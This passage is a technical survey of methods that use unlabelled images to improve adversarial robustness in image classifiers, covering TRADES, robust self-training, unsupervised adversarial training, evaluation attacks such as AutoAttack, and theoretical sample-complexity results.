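# Using unlabelled data in adversarial training

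## Adversarial training and its need for data

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, to give the right answer even after someone has made small, deliberate changes to the input. Many other defences against such changes have failed under closer testing. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested more than 50 published classifiers, and the most robust ones relied on variations of adversarial training. The method needs much more data than ordinary training, and labels are the expensive part of that data because people have to supply them. Unlabelled images cost little because a program can gather millions of them from the web. Since 2019, researchers have tried to use these images, either by having one model predict labels for them or by requiring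 a model to give the same answer on a clean image and an attacked copy.

### The min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers limit the change with a perturbation budget, ε, and let the attacker pick any input within distance ε of the original. For images, the distance is usually the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the usual budget is 8/255 (some papers use 0.031, which is nearly the same). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every one of them by up to 8, which a person will rarely notice. The budget has to stay small because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

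Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The attack needs to be named because nobody can compute the worst allowed change to an input exactly for a large network, so every published figure depends on how close the attack comes to finding it.

Ordinary training chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over inputs x and labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst case inside the average:

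$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: find the change δ that hurts the current network most. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem: find parameters for which even that change does little harm. For the inner part, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

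$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

from a random starting point near the original image. The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss. The sign keeps only "up" or "down", α is the step size, and the projection Π pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. A single such step of size ε, without the random start, is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

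Adversarial training runs this attack on every batch against the current network, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. Danskin's theorem shows that for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Neural networks do not meet its conditions exactly, but the loss fell steadily in practice. Networks trained instead on single-step FGSM examples at large budgets overfitted to that narrow set of examples and had no robustness against PGD. The repeated steps typically make the method more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

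A wide residual network adversarially trained on all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 training images reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% clean accuracy.

### The part of the error that needs no label

An attacked input can end up in the wrong class for two reasons. Either the model misclassified it before anyone touched it, or the model had it right and the attack changed the answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this as an exact sum:

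$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{clean}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

where the boundary error is the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to push it across. The boundary error still mentions the true label, in the words "correctly classified". Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, removed it with a simple bound. If an attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, then it has changed the answer, so

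$$R_{\text{robust}} \;\le\; R_{\text{clean}} + \Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(x') \ne f(x)\big]$$

The last term is the smoothness loss. It can exceed the boundary error because it also counts inputs that the model already misclassifies and whose predicted class changes under perturbation. It doesn't depend on the label y, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate it.

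For the network of Mądry and colleagues, clean error accounts for about 13 percentage points and the attack adds roughly 41 more, so three quarters of the robust error is in the part that the smoothness loss bounds. Training still needs labels, however, to tie the smooth function to the right classes. A classifier that puts every input in the same class has a smoothness loss of zero and is useless. Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which clean accuracy and robustness conflict completely. Inputs lie on a line, and the true class alternates in stretches of length ε. The classifier that follows the true classes has no clean error, but an attacker can defeat it everywhere. The constant classifier is wrong half the time with or without an attacker, so it has the lower robust error.

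Their training loss, TRADES, keeps both terms and sets a weight between them:

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

Here f(x) is the vector of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. The second penalises the difference between the outputs on the clean input and the attacked copy. Implementations usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) points out that the order of the two distributions differs between the original paper and its code. In the code, the clean output takes the place of the label, and the attacked output has to match it. The inner search has to start from a copy of x with a little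 random noise added, because at x′ = x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

The weight 1/λ, which other papers write as β, controls how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for stability. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 (a much smaller network), 50,000 labels and a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lifted robust accuracy by about 18 points, from 26.53% to 44.68%, and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points, from 91.31% to 87.01%. Raising it further to 5 lifted robust accuracy by only about 6 more points, to 50.64%, and lowered clean accuracy by about another 5, to 81.72%.

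Zhang and colleagues noted that the second term can take unlabelled inputs without alteration. However, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) reports that TRADES performs poorly when used this way. Most later methods therefore also give the unlabelled inputs some kind of target.

### The generalisation gap

Mądry and colleagues expected further progress to come partly from larger networks. A year later, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that their adversarially trained wide residual network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, even under PGD attack. On test images, its robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget was 47% (most later papers give 46% for the model of Mądry and colleagues), while its clean accuracy was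 about 87%. The network thus had enough capacity to withstand attacks on nearly all of its 50,000 training images, but this robustness did not carry over to new ones. Clean accuracy falls far less between training and test images, since well-tuned convolutional networks rarely overfit much on standard image sets.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a gap can be unavoidable. For a simple artificial data distribution, learning a robust classifier takes many more samples than learning an accurate one, whatever the learning algorithm and however much computation it uses. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) calls this difference the sample complexity gap. Schmidt and colleagues also looked for it in real images by training networks on nested, class-balanced subsets of increasing size. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD and kept the best result over several training budgets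 and, where they tried more than one, network sizes. Reaching any given level of robust accuracy took considerably more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. On a large set of house-number photographs, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

The proof concerns an artificial distribution, and the gap between robust training and test accuracy varies between datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both stayed close together at around 90%. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so rounding each pixel to whichever is nearer undoes most of an attack. When Schmidt and colleagues built this rounding into the network, it needed far fewer training images. Rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. More data therefore looked like the obvious remedy for natural photographs, but it was still unclear what kind of data was needed.

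If the shortfall lies mainly in the smoothness loss, which doesn't use labels, then unlabelled images might make up most of the shortfall. Two groups reached this idea independently in 2019. Uesato and colleagues called their methods unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), and Carmon and colleagues called theirs robust self-training (RST).

### Borrowing from semi-supervised learning

Most of the tools for using unlabelled data in adversarial training come from semi-supervised learning, a much older field that studies training on a few labelled and many unlabelled inputs. The simplest is self-training. One first trains a model, the teacher, on the labelled data and uses it to predict a class for every unlabelled input. One then trains a second model, the student, on all the data, using these predictions, called pseudo-labels, in place of the missing labels. The two models need not share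 an architecture or a training method. In robust self-training, the teacher trains in the ordinary way because it only has to be accurate on clean images, while the student trains adversarially.

A pseudo-label can be hard, meaning a single class, or soft, meaning a probability for each class. If a teacher rates an image 55% cat and 40% dog, the hard label is "cat", while the soft label keeps the probabilities. Training a student to match a teacher's probabilities is called distillation. Targets can also be fixed, meaning a teacher produces them before robust training begins, or moving, meaning they come from the current model or a teacher that is still learning, and so change during training.

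Other methods use consistency regularisers, loss terms that penalise a model for giving different outputs for two versions of the same input. One is virtual adversarial training, an earlier method for improving clean accuracy. It compares the output on an unlabelled input with the output on a slightly perturbed copy. The clean output comes from a frozen copy of the model, so the loss only pushes the perturbed output towards the clean one. This loss is almost the same as the second term of TRADES. The main difference is that virtual adversarial training uses a weaker attack, a crude one-step approximation, which is enough when clean accuracy is the only goal.

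FixMatch combines pseudo-labels with consistency, and several of the later methods use it to train their teachers. Alongside the ordinary loss on labelled images, it treats each unlabelled image as follows:

1. The model classifies a weakly altered version of the image, for instance one with a small shift or a mirror flip, and the top class becomes a hard pseudo-label.
2. If the model's probability for that class does not exceed a set threshold, the image contributes nothing to the loss on this pass.
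3. Otherwise the model learns to predict the same class for a strongly altered version of the image, such as one with heavy distortion of shape and colour.

The pseudo-labels move, since the model that makes them improves as it trains, and the threshold keeps early mistakes from feeding back into training.

Most research on semi-supervised learning deals with cases where there are too few labels to train an accurate classifier. Carmon and colleagues observe that adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 training set is different, because the labels are already enough for accuracy, though not for robustness. Good pseudo-labels are therefore easy to produce. When labels are scarce, this advantage disappears. Yang and colleagues found that both RST and the strongest form of UAT then performed poorly, which they attributed partly to weak teachers. They instead used a semi-supervised teacher,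 which learns from labelled and unlabelled inputs together.

### The image sets

Nearly all the experiments use three datasets of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including dogs, deer and frogs. CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of images but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. SVHN consists of digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers. It has about 73,000 training images and another 531,000 labelled "extra" images, and its size makes it convenient for testing whether labels matter.

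Experimenters usually imitate a shortage of labels by hiding some. Uesato and colleagues, for example, kept 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, and treated up to 32,000 and 60,000 of the other images, respectively, as unlabelled. This allows a clean comparison, because the experimenter can restore the hidden labels and measure how much difference they make. It also makes the method look somewhat better than it would with images scraped from the web, because the hidden images went through the same careful human selection as the labelled ones. Uesato and colleagues also used a smaller perturbation budget on SVHN, ε = 0.01, which is less than a third of the CIFAR-10 budget, so their high SVHN figures do not mean that the method works better there.

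### Attacks, from weaker to stronger

An attack that misses the worst allowed input makes a model look more robust than it is. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If two attacks are run on the same model with the same perturbation budget, the lower result is closer to the true value.

The weakest test in common use is PGD with 20 steps. Many papers label it FGSM with a superscript 20, although it is iterative and FGSM takes a single step. Among the reasons it can fall short, Croce and Hein single out the fixed step size, which suits only some models, and the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when a network's confidence is very high.

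Plain PGD can also fail when there are several wrong classes. It moves towards whichever wrong class looks most promising from its starting point, and that class may be out of reach within the perturbation budget while another is not. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) introduced MultiTargeted, which runs PGD separately against each wrong class, in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. In their one-dimensional example with three classes, plain PGD with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time, while MultiTargeted always succeeds. They prove that MultiTargeted finds an optimal attack on any linear model, given at least one run per wrong class. The proof does not cover deep networks, though MultiTargeted gets good results on them.

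AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn with a loss that does not depend on how confident the network is. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Across 49 non-random models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest attack possible.

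The table shows how much the choice matters for four CIFAR-10 models, all with 50,000 labels and a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 0.031. In the network names, the first number is the depth and the second is the width. UAT++ is the strongest form of unsupervised adversarial training.

| Model | Network | Unlabelled images | Clean | 20-step PGD | MultiTargeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
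| Standard adversarial training | Wide ResNet, width 10 | none | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 56.6% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| UAT++ | WRN-106-8 | 200,000 | 86.5% | 63.7% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| RST | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% | – | 59.5% |

MultiTargeted and AutoAttack give figures within about a quarter of a point of each other wherever both are available. The 20-step PGD attack gives figures 3 to 8 points higher, and the gap varies by model, so no fixed correction can convert a PGD figure into an AutoAttack figure. For example, UAT++ and RST look equal under the 20-step attack, but RST leads by 3.5 points under AutoAttack.

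Gradient masking causes much larger errors. A model masks its gradients when they give an attacker no useful direction, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces the effect to defences that break up the gradient, add randomness to the network or its input, or chain so many computations together that the gradient explodes or vanishes. Croce and Hein describe a simpler case, a published CIFAR-10 classifier so confident in its outputs that its cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel. At ε = 0.031, the model's robust accuracy was 79.67% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy component alone and 40.22% under the full set of four attacks. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made ordinary PGD work much better.

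The usual check for gradient masking is to try an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. If it succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients were misleading. Uesato and colleagues ran one such attack, SPSA, on the UAT++ model in the table. It left 64.9% robust accuracy, compared with 61.1% for a long PGD attack with many restarts, so masking probably explains little of that model's robustness, although they found signs of it on a few images. Masking is still a problem in newer defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that one recent defence had a loss surface so full of spikes that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find an adversarial example. Two standard checks for masking would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was untrustworthy.

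## A simple model in which unlabelled points replace labels

Schmidt and colleagues used a model simple enough to solve by hand to prove that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning. In 2019 three groups returned to this model and showed that the extra data need no labels. The same calculation quantifies the effect of two practical problems: teacher models give some points the wrong label, and many images from the web are irrelevant to the task.

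### Two clouds of points

The model has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, and it equals the centre of its class plus random noise:

$$x = y\mu + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each class is a round cloud of points, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. The learner does not know μ. The length of μ is √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size, while the noise on each coordinate is much larger, of order d^(1/4). One coordinate therefore gives almost no information about the class, but all d together nearly always determine it, because the centres are 2√d apart and the noise along the line between them is only of order d^(1/4).

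A linear classifier with weight vector θ answers with the sign of θᵀx. To learn θ from n labelled points, one can multiply each point by its label and take the average:

$$\hat\theta_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

Multiplying by the label turns every point into a noisy copy of μ, so the average approaches μ as n grows.

Nobody needs PGD to attack this classifier. The worst change moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of yθ, which lowers the score yθᵀx by exactly ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Carmon and colleagues write the robust error in closed form:

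$$\text{err}_{\text{robust}}(\theta) = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|} - \frac{\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

Here Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The first fraction, the alignment, measures how well θ lines up with μ. At ε = 0 only the alignment remains, and the formula gives the clean error. The attack subtracts at most ε√d/σ from the alignment. For θ = μ, the classifier with the lowest clean error, the alignment is √d/σ, so an attack with ε below 1/2 removes less than half of it. In high dimension, the clean and robust errors are then both close to zero. A very robust classifier therefore exists, but it is difficult to find from a limited sample.

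### The price of robustness in labelled points

Carmon and colleagues write the noise level as σ = (n₀d)^(1/4). The number n₀ is then roughly how many labelled points a learner needs for a useful clean accuracy. With n labelled points the alignment is about √(n/n₀), as long as n is well below √(n₀d). At n = n₀ it is about 1, which corresponds to a clean error of about 16%; the formal guarantee is an error of at most a third. To withstand the attack, the alignment has to exceed ε√d/σ, which equals ε(d/n₀)^(1/4). Squaring both sides gives

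$$n \;>\; n_0 \cdot \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

Four times this number is enough to reduce the expected robust error to 0.1%, provided that ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds some fixed constant. At a fixed perturbation budget, the number of points needed for robustness therefore grows with the square root of the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues originally chose a lower noise level, at which a single labelled point already gives 99% clean accuracy, and found that on the order of ε²√d points give 99% robust accuracy. When ε is at most ¼d^(−1/4), one point is enough for both clean and robust accuracy.

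A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this price. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learner, linear or not, has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) if it sees no more than

$$n_0 \cdot \frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\log d}$$

labelled points. A constant classifier does about as well. To see why so few points are not enough, suppose that nature draws the coordinates of μ at random from a standard normal distribution. After n samples, the learner's best estimate of each coordinate has a typical size of 1/√(1 + σ²/n), which is small when n is small. Once all d estimates are below ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimated centre from every input. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those n samples. This takes one fixed shift per class, so the attacker doesn't even have to look at the classifier.

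The upper and lower bounds are far apart. With a million coordinates, n₀ = 1 and ε = 1/2, ε²√(d/n₀) is 250. The upper bound then requires 1,000 labelled points, while the lower bound rules out only learners with one or two. The theorems establish how the gap grows with dimension, but are much less informative about its size in any particular case.

### Three ways to use unlabelled points

In this model, the self-training teacher θ̂ₙ is the average of yx over the n labelled points. It assigns each unlabelled point the pseudo-label ỹ = sign(θ̂ₙᵀx), and the student is the average of ỹx over the m unlabelled points. Carmon and colleagues proved that n₀ labels, the number that gives useful clean accuracy, are then also enough for high robust accuracy if there are enough unlabelled points. The number of unlabelled points required is a constant 72 times the number of labelled points needed in the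 fully labelled case.

Uesato and colleagues analysed the same procedure as a stand-in for UAT with fixed targets, and needed only one label. But they assumed noise at least 32 times weaker than the noise in Carmon and colleagues' model at n₀ = 1. With noise that weak, a teacher trained on a single labelled point is more than 99% accurate.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, did not use pseudo-labels. The two clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin, so the data spread out most along the line through μ and −μ. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest spread, recovers this line without labels. One labelled point is then enough to determine which end of the line belongs to which class.

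| Method | Noise σ | Budget ε | Labels | Unlabelled points | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training, weak teacher | (n₀d)^(1/4) | below 1/2 | n₀ | 288 n₀ε²√(d/n₀) | at most 0.1%, on average |
| Self-training, accurate teacher | at most d^(1/4)/32 | ¼d^(−1/4) to 1/4 | 1 | 256 ε²√d | at most 1%, with high probability |
| PCA | order d^(1/4) | at most 1/2 | 1 | order d | at most 1%, with high probability |

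The PCA theorem uses many more unlabelled points, on the order of d instead of √d. Zhai and colleagues show that this many is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Their result separates the roles of the two kinds of data most clearly, because the label contributes a single bit and the unlabelled points determine the rest of the classifier.

### The cost of wrong pseudo-labels

Suppose that a teacher is right with probability p, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the noise in the points it labels. A correctly labelled point contributes μ to the student's average and a wrongly labelled one contributes −μ, so the signal becomes

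$$p\,\mu - (1-p)\,\mu = (2p-1)\,\mu$$

The noise stays the same size because flipping the sign of symmetric noise doesn't change its distribution. Averaging over m points reduces the noise variance to σ²/m, so a student needs 1/(2p−1)² times as many points to recover the original signal-to-noise ratio. This factor is about 1.6 at p = 0.9, 9 at p = 2/3 and 100 at p = 0.55, and at p = 1/2 no amount of data helps. A mediocre teacher is therefore good enough when unlabelled data are plentiful, but one barely better than guessing is not. This fits the poor results of pseudo-labelling on images when labels are very scarce.

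Real pseudo-labels break the independence assumption, because the teacher computes them from the same noisy inputs that the student averages. Noise that pushes a point to the teacher's positive side also makes its pseudo-label positive. Carmon and colleagues deal with this by rotating the coordinates so that the first axis points along the teacher's weight vector. The pseudo-label then depends only on the first coordinate of x, so the noise in the other d − 1 directions is independent of it and averages out as before. Noise along the first axis pulls the student towards the teacher's direction, however many points are averaged, but this pull is no larger than about σ, which is small compared with the length √d of μ when the dimension is high.

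The last step is to show that enough of the pseudo-labels are right. The teacher's error is at most about a third, so the share of correct pseudo-labels should exceed the share of wrong ones by about 1/3. The proof uses only 1/6, to allow for chance variation. The inverse square of 1/6 gives a factor of 36, which a loose bound on the noise doubles to the 72 above. Uesato and colleagues handle the dependence more crudely, with a bound that holds for every pattern of signs among the pseudo-labels. This works because their teacher is so accurate.

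### The cost of irrelevant inputs

Images from the web may belong to none of the classes. Carmon and colleagues model this by letting only a share α of the unlabelled points come from the two clouds. The rest are pure noise centred on the origin, and the teacher gives each of them a label anyway. These points add nothing to the signal and as much noise as any other point, so the signal in the average shrinks from μ to αμ. By the same reasoning as for wrong labels, the student needs 1/α² times as many points in total. Only a share α of that larger total is relevant, so the number of relevant points has to grow by

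$$\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{\alpha^2} = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If half the points are relevant, the student needs four times as many in total and twice as many relevant ones. If a tenth are relevant, it needs 100 times as many in total and ten times as many relevant ones. The student would therefore do better with the relevant points alone. Carmon and colleagues also proved that the factor is tight, because for some choices of μ, self-training on a constant fraction of this total fails almost completely. This failure is specific to plain averaging. A learner that could discard the irrelevant points first would not need the extra relevant points, which is a reason to filter web images before training on them.

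Most real collections of unlabelled data are only partly relevant. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) shows that the gap between clean and robust learning also exists in a more general family of Gaussian models, and uses these models to study unlabelled data from other domains. *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (2023) gives error bounds for ordinary and robust classifiers in the two-cloud setting when the unlabelled points come from a different distribution.

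### What the model leaves out

The student in this model trains only on clean inputs. It becomes robust by estimating μ more precisely, whereas a neural network trained on more clean images in the ordinary way stays vulnerable. Carmon and colleagues note that in this model any linear classifier with high enough clean accuracy is also robust, so the model does little to explain why robust training lowers clean accuracy on images.

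The gap between the number of labels needed for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy depends on how the data is distributed. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with its class slightly more often than not. One labelled point again gives good clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robust accuracy. But rounding every coordinate first undoes the attack, much as it does on MNIST, so one labelled point is then enough for robust accuracy too, and there is no shortage of labels for unlabelled data to make up.

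Unlabelled points help so much in the Gaussian model because the positions of the clouds reveal μ up to its sign. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Unlabeled Data Help*, found a smaller benefit for a broader family of distributions. They studied the smallest error that any learner can guarantee in the worst case. With the dimension fixed, the excess over the best possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels, and unlabelled inputs alone improve this only by a constant factor. The rate can improve if the unlabelled inputs come with additional attributes, as when the task is to predict a person's gender from a hairstyle and the unlabelled photographs also show the face. These findings are compatible with the earlier theorems, which count how many points turn a useless robust classifier into a good one as the dimension grows, but they show that the result for two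 clouds does not hold in general.

Researchers still use the model to justify new methods. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restates the self-training result to motivate a consistency regulariser for images. The theorem supports this method only loosely, because it assumes fresh, independent unlabelled points and the regulariser works on altered copies of the training images. The method uses these copies in keeping with a convention that comparisons of adversarial training methods use no additional data.

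### Beyond Gaussian data

For any distribution, robust error is at most the clean error plus the smoothness loss. Zhai and colleagues replace the clean error in this bound with the error on the labelled sample plus the usual allowance for overfitting, so labels are needed only to control clean error, as in learning without an attacker. But the smoothness loss in their bound is still its true value over all inputs, and the theorem doesn't give the number of unlabelled points a learner needs to make it small.

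Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, answered both halves of the question for the worst possible distribution. They study a fixed class of classifiers with a set of allowed changes around each input. In ordinary learning theory, the number of labels needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible combination. Attias and colleagues use a robust version, VC_U, which counts a labelling only if the classifier gives the same answer throughout the allowed set around each point. VC_U never exceeds the VC dimension and can be far smaller.

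If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, a learner needs on the order of VC_U/ρ labels, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a robust error of ρ. It also needs about as many unlabelled points as a fully supervised learner would need labelled ones. The total amount of data is therefore nearly the same, but most of it doesn't need labels.

An example with pairs of balls shows that unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed by an arbitrarily large factor. The two balls in each pair touch at a single point. Every classifier in the class is constant on exactly one ball of each pair, and the label of that ball is known in advance. A learner therefore only has to find out which ball of each pair contains data, because this determines how to classify the point where they touch. Unlabelled points are as useful for this as labelled ones. With n pairs, a supervised learner needs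 on the order of n labels, while a semi-supervised learner needs a constant number.

Their algorithm closely resembles robust self-training:

1. For every classifier in the class, count any input on which an allowed change alters its answer as a mistake. This reduces the complexity of the class from its VC dimension to VC_U.
2. Use the labelled points to learn a teacher with low clean error. The teacher need not be robust.
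3. Let the teacher label the unlabelled points.
4. Run a robust supervised learner on these pseudo-labelled points.

The proof divides the permitted error ρ into three equal parts. The teacher may be wrong on ρ/3 of the inputs. Because the ideal classifier disagrees with the teacher's mistakes, it appears to have a robust error of up to ρ/3 on the pseudo-labelled data. The robust learner may do worse than the ideal classifier by another ρ/3. Measuring the result against the true labels instead of the teacher's adds the final ρ/3.

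The guarantee is much weaker when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, which is the realistic case for photographs. Let η be the lowest robust error in the class. With few labels, the algorithm guarantees only a robust error of at most 3η + ρ, so if the best classifier has a robust error of 20%, the bound is a little over 60%. Attias and colleagues proved that reaching η + ρ can require as many labels as the known minimum for supervised learning, even if the learner knows the distribution of inputs exactly. With a number of labels proportional to VC_U, no method can guarantee a factor below 3/2 on η, and they left open what the best factor between 3/2 and 3 is. Unlabelled data can therefore replace nearly all the labels when some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, but it generally can't when the aim is to match the best classifier.

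The algorithm also relies on intricate subroutines that are impractical for images. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) avoids them by relaxing the goal slightly. It compares the learner's robustness at one perturbation budget with the best achievable at a slightly larger one. The learner uses the unlabelled points to make a finite list of candidate classifiers and the labelled points to choose among them. The number of labels stays comparable, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the factor of 3 remains when no classifier is perfectly robust. The method is easier to state and analyse but no more practical, because building the list requires going through every possible labelling of the unlabelled points, and the number of labellings doubles with each additional point.

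## Unsupervised adversarial training: fixed and moving targets compared

The self-training student in the two-cloud model only averages points with fixed pseudo-labels. A neural network can instead use its own predictions as targets, which move as it trains. Uesato and colleagues compared fixed and moving targets, taking their moving-target loss almost unchanged from virtual adversarial training.

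### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues proposed virtual adversarial training in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and developed it further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). In place of a true label, the attack works against the network's current prediction, a "virtual" label:

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x+r)\big)$$

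Here p(·|x) is the list of class probabilities for input x, and θ̂ is a frozen copy of the current parameters θ. The full training loss is the ordinary loss on the labelled images plus the average of this term over all images, labelled or not.

As in TRADES, the gradient is zero at the clean image, so Miyato and colleagues use the curvature instead. Close to x the divergence is about ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Repeatedly multiplying a random direction by H turns it towards this eigenvector. This doesn't require computing H itself, because the gradient of the divergence a tiny distance along a direction d is proportional to Hd. One multiplication was enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the clean error was 14.18% with one, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Training takes at most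 about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

The perturbation's direction matters a good deal. With a small convolutional network and no image augmentation, Miyato and colleagues reached a clean error of 14.87% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels when they perturbed the images in adversarial directions, against 18.56% with random directions. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the errors were 6.83% and 8.41%. A larger network and an extra term that rewards confident predictions lowered the error with adversarial directions to 13.15% on CIFAR-10 and 4.28% on SVHN.

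A two-dimensional example with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points shows where the gain comes from. Early in training, the decision boundary runs through clusters of points, and the loss is high there. Training moves the boundary into the gaps between clusters, and each cluster takes the class of the labelled points within it.

The method is designed to improve clean accuracy, and its settings reflect this. It measures distance with the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the change, and the perturbation budget ε that worked best on CIFAR-10 made the perturbed images almost unrecognisable. Using the same idea for robustness requires changing both the budget and the attack.

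### Moving targets

UAT-OT, the moving-target version of unsupervised adversarial training, makes both changes ("OT" stands for online targets). It limits each pixel's change to ε and replaces the one-step approximation with ten steps of PGD:

$$L_{\mathrm{OT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)$$

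This is a differentiable stand-in for the smoothness loss. Ordinary adversarial training on the labelled images supplies the rest of the objective.

To generate the attack in UAT-OT, Uesato and colleagues treat the network's top class on the clean image as the true label and run PGD against it, although the formula maximises the KL divergence directly. They suspect that direct maximisation fails when the random starting point happens to raise the probability of the top class, because raising it further also increases the divergence and so the attack moves in a harmless direction. Zhang and colleagues had found a random start sufficient for TRADES, but the hard label worked better for UAT-OT. The training loss on the resulting image is still the KL divergence.

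Treating θ̂ as constant is called a stop-gradient. Without it, the two predictions can also agree by both becoming uninformative. When Uesato and colleagues removed the stop-gradient and gave the unlabelled images no pseudo-labels, the network learned to give every class the same probability on those images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance even without an attack. Removing the stop-gradient on labelled images did not have this effect, since the true labels already rule out the uninformative solution.

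### Fixed targets and the combined loss

UAT-FT uses fixed targets. As in robust self-training, an ordinarily trained teacher gives each unlabelled image a hard pseudo-label ŷ(x), which the student learns to predict under attack:

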